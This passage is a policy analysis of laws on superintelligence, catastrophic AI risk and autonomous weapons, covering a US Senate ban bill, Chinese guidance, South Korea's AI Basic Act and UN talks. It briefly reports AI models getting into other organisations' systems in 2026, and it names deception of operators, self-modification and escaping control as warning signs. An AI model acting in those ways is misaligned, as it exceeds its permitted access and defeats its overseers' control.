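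Hawley and Blumenthal's U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), uses the word "superintelligence" for a more modest purpose. An Energy Department testing programme would help Congress determine whether AI could reach superintelligence or "pose existential threats to humanity". If superintelligence seemed likely, the programme would propose responses, potentially including nationalisation. Developers would have to take part, and those that deployed a model without doing so would face penalties of at least $1 million a day. Their liability would depend on whether they had joined the programme, which is easy to tell, rather than on the meaning of superintelligence. The drawback is that Congress would have to act again once it had the programme's findings, perhaps quickly.

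### Banning the warning signs

The bill partly avoids the measurement problem by also naming capabilities that might appear before superintelligence does. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which suggests monitoring rather than an automatic ban. According to Common Dreams, Casar told reporters that the bill also targets recursive self-improvement.

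These characteristics are easier to test for than the ability to take over, but they are also much more common than superintelligence. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie if a user asks for one, and many AI agents can edit the files that contain their own instructions. If "deceive humans" covers lies written on request, the bill would ban a large part of the current market. A more reasonable bill would limit the term to systems that deceive their own operators without instruction, and would set a minimum for how much help with a weapon counts. The easiest part of the bill to apply would probably affect existing products long before a court had to decide whether any system was superintelligent.

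### Fair notice in criminal law

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the federal government from punishing someone under a law so unclear that ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. Lawyers call such a law void for vagueness. The rule gives people fair notice and stops police and prosecutors from making up the standard as they go along. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required people wandering the streets to show the police "credible and reliable" identification, because it let each officer decide what was credible.

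*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is closer to the superintelligence bill. A federal law lengthened the sentences of people with earlier convictions for crimes involving a "serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime and guess how risky it was. The Supreme Court held that the law was too vague because it left unclear both how to estimate the risk and how much risk was enough. The Court did not doubt that legislators could generally apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what somebody had actually done.

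The takeover test falls between those two situations. A jury could examine a real system, which is better than considering an imaginary burglary, but it would have to imagine a struggle between that system and humanity and decide who would win. Experts who had studied the system for years might disagree. The performance test involves less speculation, but a company can't follow it with confidence until someone specifies which humans to compare the system with and how to count domains.

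Several things would help the government defend the law. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so a researcher who had no idea that a system might qualify would not be guilty. This protection matters because developers can't fully know what a model will be able to do before they train it. Courts also tolerate more vagueness when a business can ask the regulator what a rule means, as the Supreme Court noted in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a case about a licence to sell drug accessories. The requirement to submit plans would give companies that chance once the department existed. Finally, a defendant whose system plainly outperformed every human expert at everything would usually fail if it argued that the law was unclear about weaker systems.

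But requiring recklessness doesn't entirely solve the problem, because people can consciously ignore a risk only if they know what it is a risk of. An executive who compares a model with the best specialists may sincerely believe that it is far from superintelligent, while a prosecutor who compares it with an average adult believes that it already is. A government that disliked a particular company would have considerable freedom to choose the comparison that counted against it. The pause on advanced AI avoids this weakness because it depends on a compute threshold.

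The sponsors compare the bill's penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison supports the severity of the penalties but not the definition of superintelligence. A nuclear weapon needs particular materials and releases energy in a particular way, so physicists rarely disagree about whether an object is one.

A better draft could keep the long prison sentences but reserve them for executives who disobey the department. Officials would first tell a company in writing that its system appeared to fall under the ban and order it to stop. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders work roughly like this. But officials would have to notice the system first, and an order may arrive too late if the system can already resist being switched off. Plans submitted before training would reduce that danger, at least for companies that were honest in them.

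### The case for a ban

The bill followed a 2025 statement by the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Sanders used the statement in a finding of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a March bill to halt construction of new data centres until Congress had passed protections against AI. In that bill superintelligence was a reason for the halt, and no one would have had to define it. In September Sanders put a ban on superintelligence in the operative text of a bill and dropped the statement's two conditions. Even if scientists came to agree that superintelligence was safe, the new ban would stay in force until Congress changed it.

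Most of the sponsors' evidence comes from the incidents of summer 2026, when models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' systems. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* also lists promises the companies had made. Meta had said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors present the bill as a way to hold companies to these promises.

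These incidents are relevant to whether companies could contain a more capable system, since they failed to contain the models they have. They don't show that superintelligence is near, and they support rules on testing and containment more directly than a permanent ban. A ban makes most sense if a single failure would be final, because regulators couldn't then learn from accidents and tighten the rules, as they do with aircraft. Anyone who thinks people could recover from a superintelligence getting loose has much less reason to support a ban.

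Some people at the companies share the assumption. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, and that nobody should gamble on it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Their views deserve attention because they know the technology and have something to lose by speaking, but we can't infer from a few endorsements how common such views are among their colleagues.

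### The case against it

Some critics of the bill agree that superintelligence is dangerous but disagree with banning it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". He had earlier urged Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping to reach an enforceable and verifiable deal on AI.

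His preference for a deal reflects a common objection, which Casar said he had heard from people in the technology industry. The pause would bind American companies from the first day, while Chinese ones would stop only if diplomacy succeeded. Casar replied that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good answer to companies that want to regulate themselves, but it doesn't address what happens if Chinese companies continue.

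Trump made the competitive argument more bluntly when he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States would encourage the technology. His argument assumes that the winner would control what it had built, which the bill's sponsors deny. If they are right, the first country to build superintelligence would only be the first to lose control of it. If they are wrong, a unilateral ban could give a rival government an enormous advantage. The bill's ban and pause don't depend on foreign agreement, so its supporters have to be fairly confident that the winner would not have control.

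Trump directed his administration to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The change would not affect a statute with its own definition, but voters who hear that Congress wants to ban superintelligence may reasonably think the ban would cover every chatbot.

Others reject the premise. Axios describes a view that talk of an AI apocalypse is a kind of advertising for the industry, and that society should concentrate on harms at a human scale. That suspicion is more plausible for warnings in a sales pitch than for this bill, because a company might like its product to be seen as powerful enough to overthrow governments but would not want to face the corporate death penalty.

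The bill was still in committee in early November 2026, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Casar and Sanders had wanted the party to make it a top priority if that happened. The sponsors could use a new version in January to specify which humans a superintelligence has to surpass.

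## China and South Korea: extreme risk in guidance and in statute

Opponents of an American ban on superintelligence ask what Chinese companies would do while it was in force. Chinese officials have acknowledged that AI could spread knowledge of weapons or escape human control, but mainly in guidance that is not legally binding. South Korea's AI Basic Act is binding and sets safety duties for the most powerful systems, but it doesn't name any catastrophic outcome.

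### China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

China published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025 at a cybersecurity conference in Kunming (Jiang, 2025, *New AI safety governance framework unveiled*). TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, issued it with the national computer emergency response centre. Both work under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). Experts from universities, laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed. The framework is not binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version, from September 2024, as a governance "toolbox" rather than hard law.

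The framework's passage on weapons concerns "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons", rather than loss of control over an AI system. It warns that terrorists could obtain this knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and uses them in its answer. One proposed remedy is to keep sensitive material about these weapons out of the training data. That would limit what a model memorises, but a model that can search for documents may still find the material after training.

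The framework separately addresses loss of control over AI systems. Version 2.0 added preventing it to the governing principles. An appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control and states that people should "retain the final decision-making authority" at critical stages. For "extreme situations", the framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control".

Chinese writers had not settled what "loss of control" means for AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). In ordinary Chinese, the term can mean that a machine no longer works according to its rules or people's wishes, or that people can no longer operate and manage it. Under the first meaning, a misbehaving chatbot might count as a loss of control. Engineers can follow guidance despite that ambiguity, but a court would need a clearer definition to decide whether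 to fine a company.

Commentators have used stronger language about the framework. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that it had brought AI's "existential risks" into policy, citing the development of weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI behaviour as examples. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, in a commentary on the CAC's website, described the framework as protecting national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Wang's reading carries some weight because the CAC published it, but a commentary on non-binding guidance creates no duty.

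Version 2.0 also grades risks on five levels, from low to "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The grade depends on where and how widely people use a system, and on how intelligent it is. Regulators can judge all three before anyone is hurt, whereas a casualty threshold requires them to predict how many people a system might harm. But Sheehan and Singer call the grading system "relatively high-level" and expect that sectoral regulators will have to adapt it.

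### What binding Chinese rules require

China's main binding rules for chatbots are the Cyberspace Administration of China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. Providers whose models could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register them and pass a security assessment before release. They must show that their models uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination, respect individual rights and are adequately reliable (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). A recommended national standard from April 2025 explains how to test for 31 categories of risk, covering content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. A developer could probably meet the standard without testing whether a model resists being shut down.

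The Interim Measures apply to services for the public. If a company trained a very capable model and used it only for its own research, the duty to register would probably not apply, even though the model could escape control inside the company. California's law at least requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use.

In October 2025 China's legislators amended the Cybersecurity Law, adding general language on monitoring and assessing AI risks and on security oversight. Zhang and colleagues identify no duty in it concerning weapons or loss of control. They conclude that catastrophic risk from frontier AI has entered Chinese policy through non-binding documents, while the existing rules mainly address harmful content and security.

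China's emergency plans come closer to treating AI as a source of disaster. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents with earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. They may be right, but the list also includes network data security, and a data breach can be serious without killing anyone. The plan does not show how large an AI disaster officials had in mind, and Zhang and colleagues report no resulting duty on developers.

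TC260 added some detail in September 2025 with non-binding emergency guidelines for generative AI services. These sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and advise providers to prepare for emergencies, monitor their models continuously, respond quickly and review what went wrong. The sequence comes from China's Emergency Response Law, which also governs responses to natural disasters and epidemics.

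Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as an event likely to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They consider this consistent with both the threshold in California's SB 53 and the most severe tier in China's National Natural Disaster Relief Emergency Plan. The similarity suggests that officials in two very different systems regard harm on roughly this scale as exceptional. But the Chinese tier comes from a plan for floods and earthquakes, so the similarity does not mean that China has adopted California's definition. Zhang and colleagues also require lasting effects over a wide area, so a chemical accident that killed 60 people in one building might meet California's definition but not theirs.

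Chinese regulators can act against an AI system without any law on catastrophic risk. In early 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. Central regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. The emergency response centre warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. That would be a minor loss of control, and existing powers were enough to deal with it. Those powers might be less useful against a developer whose model was dangerous but had not yet caused a data problem.

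### How Chinese guidance becomes a rule

Guidance in China can be an early step towards formal standards and binding rules. Four months after the first version of the framework appeared, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States does.

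Labelling fits the Communist Party's long-standing interest in controlling information, which has driven most of China's binding AI rules. Sheehan and Singer think that priority is unlikely to change. The passages on weapons and human control may therefore take much longer to become binding, if they ever do.

Voluntary action by Chinese developers has been patchy. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments in December 2024, promising to test models before release. But Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by the social enterprise Concordia AI in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators make evaluations of catastrophic risk compulsory and require each frontier developer to maintain a policy stating which safeguards it will add when a model reaches a dangerous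 level of capability.

A more recent document uses the word "existential". The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Tencent and foreign universities, defines "Catastrophic and Existential Risks" as widespread, hard to reverse and potentially threatening to humanity's "long-term survival and development". This is close to Bostrom's concept because it covers humanity's development as well as its survival. The report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment and keeping the ability to shut systems down. It also acknowledges that people do not yet understand what could trigger such a catastrophe, and says it does not represent any country's position.

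### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires "AI business operators" to assess and manage risks. The term includes both companies that build models and those that deploy them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that the Act was the only law in its survey outside the EU that required developers to evaluate their models.

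The Act's Enforcement Decree, a set of binding rules made under the statute, identifies the most powerful systems by three conditions, all of which a system must meet:

- its training used at least 10^26 operations
- it is state of the art
- it passes a test of severity

South Korea uses the same compute threshold as California but adds two conditions that California does not. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall below the Korean threshold, but the EU would presume it has high-impact capabilities.

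The second condition could also remove a model from the category as it ages. Suppose a company releases a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations that can help a novice make a biological weapon. If officials compare it with the much better models available three years later, it may no longer count as state of the art, although it can still help a novice make the weapon. Limiting the duties to the newest models saves companies and regulators effort, but it makes more sense for unfamiliar dangers than for ones that testers have already found.

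The Act does not name CBRN weapons, loss of control or any other catastrophic outcome. Schwab and colleagues classify the risks it covers as general risks and risks to critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability. An engineered pandemic would harm public health, so a regulator could argue that a developer should have considered it. But the developer could reply that nothing in the Act required it to test whether its model could help someone engineer a pathogen. The regulator's argument would be even harder to make about a model that evaded control without damaging anything.

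The Act also has no channel for reporting serious incidents. The only Korean reporting provision that Schwab and colleagues found is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies, which ask firms to report immediately any actual or possible AI incident that could become systemic. The guidelines cover near misses, but only in finance, and firms face no penalty for failing to report. In summer 2026 the government was consulting on a draft notice for operators above the compute threshold, which may partly close the gap.

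These findings call for a little caution because Schwab and colleagues had no fluent Korean reader on their team. They used AI-assisted translation, checked passages by translating them back, and asked experts to resolve differences.

### How rare such provisions are

The survey covers twenty jurisdictions with no frontier developer of their own, including Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the EU as a bloc. It leaves out the United States and China. In June and July 2026 the researchers searched official texts for provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded a provision as absent only after completing the search for that jurisdiction, and outside experts checked the results. They found 382 relevant provisions in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills,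 but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law.

Schwab and colleagues made an exception for provisions on loss of control or AI help with CBRN weapons, counting them as relevant even if the document never mentioned general-purpose AI. This made them easier to find than other provisions, so their scarcity is more striking.

| Risk named in a provision on risk assessment | Number of provisions |
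|---|---|
| Cross-cutting risks | 29 |
| Fundamental rights | 21 |
| Cyber risks | 21 |
| Democracy or manipulation of society | 15 |
| Loss of control | 11 |
| Help with CBRN weapons | 11 |
| Concentration of power | 5 |

One provision can name several risks, so the rows overlap. The EU accounts for much of the total. Six of the CBRN provisions call for an assessment before release. Five are in EU documents, which include the voluntary code of practice, and the sixth is in a voluntary testing framework from Singapore. All five provisions that call for a pre-release assessment of loss of control come from the EU.

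Of the 127 prohibitions that the researchers found, 90 ban a use of AI and only 24 ban a capability. Only one of the 127 concerns CBRN weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capabilities. Jurisdictions that address loss of control describe it so differently that a company could comply with one and learn little about how to comply with another. Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates rule out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people. The Australian state of New South Wales refers to limits on self-replication and to kill switches, while Indian guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions.

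Schwab and colleagues chose the jurisdictions deliberately rather than at random, so the counts do not measure how common such rules are worldwide. They also excluded defence and national security law, where governments may well have put some rules on weapons. They based their categories partly on the EU AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers them best.

### What guidance can and cannot do

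TC260 revised its framework about a year after the first version, adding detail on weapons and loss of control without needing legislators to agree that either was likely. That is an advantage when evidence is limited. Companies have less reason to fight wording that cannot lead to a fine, and officials can correct a bad definition in the next version. But officials can also quietly drop a good definition, and nobody can take a company to court merely for ignoring the framework's advice on circuit breakers.

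Guidance can still put pressure on companies when it comes from a regulator they depend on. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that people there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence. Chinese developers have a similar reason to listen to the CAC, which oversees the registration of their public models. But that pressure probably works best on the subjects the regulator checks before release, and in China those checks mostly concern content.

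South Korea has the opposite problem. Its government has a statute to enforce, but would have to persuade a court that general words about public health or infrastructure cover a danger the Act never mentions. Without passing a new statute, it could make this easier by publishing guidance for the operators the Act already binds that names CBRN weapons and loss of control as risks. A court might not treat the guidance as law, but a developer would find it harder to claim that it had never thought to test for these risks.

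## Autonomous weapons and the exclusion of military AI

An autonomous weapon system can find, select and attack a target without a person approving the strike. Few uses of AI are more directly lethal, yet the EU AI Act, the Council of Europe's AI convention and California's SB 53 all exclude military activity to some degree. Governments have discussed separate rules for these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding.

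### What makes a weapon autonomous

A person activates an autonomous weapon, which then compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of a target. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A drone is not autonomous if a pilot watches the video feed and decides when to fire. Some autonomous weapons don't use AI. A ship's defensive gun, for example, can shoot down missiles by following fixed rules about their speed and direction. AI lets a weapon recognise many more kinds of target, but can make the weapon's behaviour harder to predict.

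Governments disagree mainly about how much a person must do when autonomous weapons are used. The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a congressional researcher's explanation that this does not mean manual control. An officer can study the area, decide to deploy the weapon and leave it to operate alone.

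U.S. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), is stricter. It would give a designated commander "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over the use of force. It would also bar an unmanned weapon that had lost its communications link from attacking any target that an authorised person had not already selected. That restriction would put armies at a disadvantage, because enemies jam radio links and an autonomous drone can keep fighting without one.

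Schiff's bill defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets by itself, while another bill before the U.S. Congress uses "select and engage". Under Schiff's wording, a missile launcher that identified aircraft but waited for a person to fire might count as autonomous. It could also meet the bill's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. This overlap matters little in Schiff's bill, which applies the same design rules to both types, but it would matter a great deal in a ban on autonomous weapons.

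Part of the disagreement comes from the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, which requires attackers to check that a target is lawful. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* argues that this duty applies to the particular object under attack. Mobile rocket launchers may be lawful targets, but someone still has to establish that what a sensor has detected is a launcher "rather than an ice-cream van". Sari (2026) concludes that nobody can complete this check when activating the weapon, because the weapon has not yet found its target. Either the machine must therefore do some of the checking or a person must stay involved.

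### Mass harm and the ordinary harms of war

Drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, according to a UN figure in KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), which adds that people still control such drones remotely. War can therefore kill many civilians without fully autonomous weapons. California's threshold of 50 casualties would be of little use for military AI, because an artillery battery could exceed it within hours. A weapon that kills 50 enemy soldiers may also have worked lawfully and as intended, whereas the same number of deaths from a civilian AI product would mean that something had gone badly wrong. A law on military AI needs to address the danger that autonomy adds.

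One such danger is scale. An attack by 10,000 remotely piloted drones needs many trained pilots, any of whom might refuse to take part or warn somebody. If the drones choose their own targets, a small team might be able to launch them all. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told KPBS that individuals and criminal groups can already buy or build some autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons.

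It would still be extraordinarily hard to kill everyone on Earth with small drones, because attackers would run out of explosives, fuel and launch sites long before they had killed everyone. The more plausible existential danger is political. Dictators have always needed soldiers willing to shoot, but a dictator with enough autonomous weapons might not need them. If that made a regime impossible to remove, it could permanently destroy humanity's potential in Bostrom's sense, even with most people still alive.

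Autonomy might also make wars escalate faster. If two armies' weapons respond to each other within seconds, one mistaken identification could start an exchange of fire before any commander understands what is happening. Direct evidence is limited because armed forces have used drones that strike independently in only a few instances, according to activists cited in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

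Escalation would be most dangerous between nuclear powers. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. A system that launched automatically on such a report could have started a nuclear war, which the 2024 RAND assessment lists among the possible causes of human extinction. Nuclear command is the military use of AI most clearly connected to existential risk as US law defines it.

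### Why civilian laws leave out the military

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the operator is an army or a company. Recital 24 justifies this mainly on the grounds that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is a more suitable framework for regulating the use of lethal force.

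The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so the Act can apply if police adopt military software to search crowds for suspects. The exclusion also refers to AI systems rather than general-purpose models. A company that sells a powerful model to both hospitals and a defence ministry should therefore still have to assess systemic risk, even though the ministry's weapon falls outside the Act.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes "matters relating to national defence" because the organisation's founding statute of 1949 puts national defence outside its remit. Governments also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law.

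SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government." Under the US Constitution, a state generally can't regulate federal operations, so California could not have told the Pentagon how to use its weapons. It had more freedom to regulate the Pentagon's suppliers, and the exclusion gives up some of that freedom. Risks from unlawful federal activity still count, but a developer is unlikely to publish an assessment of what would happen if the government, a major customer, broke the law.

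An obvious objection to these laws is that they regulate software that sorts job applications but not software that selects people to kill. European and Californian legislators can answer that they lacked the authority to do more. The US Congress cannot, because it has clear power over the American armed forces. Yet most of the rules on autonomous weapons are still in a Pentagon directive, which the executive branch can change or waive.

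That became a practical concern in 2026. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered AI suppliers in January to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon retaliated. In June, President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09. The administration's budget request would also cut two-thirds of the funding for the office that tests weapons.

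For a time, one of the main restrictions on putting a frontier model in an autonomous weapon was a private contract. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver of the directive within 30 days and give its reasons, as Basumallik and colleagues explain. Legislators receive this report only after the Pentagon has granted the waiver.

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed stronger rules in its defence bill for fiscal year 2027. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon would have to record how the weapons selected targets. The Pentagon would also collect data on failures and near misses, a kind of early warning that SB 53 mostly leaves out. But in the same bill, the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Liang called the bill's path through Congress uncertain and described the House version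 as less specific.

### Brazil's prohibition

Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, is a rare attempt to ban autonomous weapons in a general AI law. According to Brasil 247's *Regulamentação da IA deve ser votada na Câmara*, the bill prohibits them as systems of "excessive risk," along with systems for producing child sexual abuse material.

The text that the Brazilian Senate passed in December 2024 bans autonomous weapons but excludes AI developed and used solely for national defence. An autonomous weapon built for the Brazilian army would probably fall within that exclusion, which would leave the ban to cover police forces, private security firms and criminals. The ban would not stop an arms race between countries, but it would still be useful because treaties on the conduct of war generally don't cover ordinary policing or crime.

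The ban is also not in force. The president of the Chamber of Deputies promised a vote in June 2026, but Diário do Nordeste's *Projetos sobre IA ganham força no Congresso* reported that month that the bill had stalled because deputies could not agree on parts of the Senate's text. If the Chamber changes the bill, it must go back to the Senate, as Correio Braziliense's *Câmara vai votar projeto que restringe poder das big techs* (2026) notes. Most of the debate in these reports is about copyright, online platforms and elections, so the weapons ban is probably not causing the delay.

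### Keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 states a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a President's decision to use nuclear weapons. The policy statement carries no penalty. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not sign a treaty.

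The Senate committee's 2027 bill would turn the principle into a prohibition on using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought a similar ban in 2023. The rule reserves one specific decision for people, so applying it doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability, count likely deaths or decide whether a model is at the frontier.

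A President could still base that decision on a computer's advice. Suppose an AI system analyses satellite data, reports an attack with 98% confidence and recommends a response, and the President has ten minutes to choose. A launch would comply with the ban because a person made the decision, but the system's advice might have determined it in practice. Petrov was useful in 1983 because he questioned the warning itself. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, but the committee left it out. A broader rule could also require people to confirm a warning through a source that doesn't depend on the same AI system.

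### The two-tier text

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. From 2024 a group of government experts worked on possible elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Its December draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes them as weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. Delegations had worked through several versions of the definition that September (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). The word "lethal" was one point of dispute, and under the December draft a weapon counts even if its user employs it only to destroy objects.

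The group changed the wording again before adopting its final report in September 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of" doing, regardless of what it was designed to do. On his reading, some typical cases would probably be classified as follows.

| Weapon | Covered? | Reason |
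|---|---|---|
| A drone whose pilot must choose and attack each target | No | A person selects the target |
| A missile sent against one tank formation that officers have identified | Probably not | The officers have chosen the specific group |
| A drone sent to destroy any tank of a certain model in an area | Yes | The system decides which tanks to attack |
| A piloted drone with an autonomous mode that its pilot leaves off | Probably | It is capable of attacking by itself |

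Schiff's bill draws the same line between a particular formation of tanks and a particular model of tank.

The December draft has two tiers, prohibiting some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest. The first tier bans the use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. It also bans the use of autonomous weapons if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as that law requires. Existing law already forbids attacks with weapons that can't be used lawfully, so this tier adds less than it may seem to.

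The second tier is more relevant to mass harm. It calls for limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system can make autonomously. People should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, and the system should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, even through machine learning. These measures address scale and loss of control, though their wording includes neither "catastrophic" nor "existential". But the draft mostly says that states "should" adopt them.

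The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, wants to add a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly (ICRC working paper, 2026). That would be a real change, because it would forbid even a weapon that correctly identified enemy soldiers and attacked only them. It would also be the most useful rule against a massacre carried out by machines. A machine could still be allowed to destroy a tank with four people inside, but not to shoot the soldier standing next to it. The practical reason is that a tank is much easier to recognise than a person who has just surrendered. The ICRC's legal adviser Georgia Hinds also gave KPBS a moral reason, which is that an algorithm should never determine who lives, however accurate it becomes.

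Russia takes nearly the opposite view. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the Russian delegate said that existing law was enough, that autonomous weapons had big advantages and that each state should decide how people control them. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes to the text at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. Turkey accepted the report on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations, and opposed using it as the basis for a binding instrument. The experts had reached consensus partly by leaving open whether there should be a binding instrument.

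### The November 2026 review conference

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The General Assembly gave the idea political support, adopting its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4 and another a year later by 166 to 3. As the March 2026 session of the Geneva talks began, the chair warned that progress was urgently needed (Le Poidevin, 2026). During one week of that session, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from just over 40 to more than 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

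In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee that called for negotiations on an instrument. Such resolutions do not bind governments, and voting for one does not commit a state to a particular treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

The review conference opened on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding instrument, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed. Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines. Ukraine, which relies heavily on drones in its war with Russia, was among the countries that backed or could accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість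 про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

Early on 21 November the conference agreed on a compromise that gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. A binding treaty remains possible, as Nakamitsu says, but the CCW decides by consensus, so any state that blocked a mandate to negotiate one in 2026 can also block the treaty in 2028.

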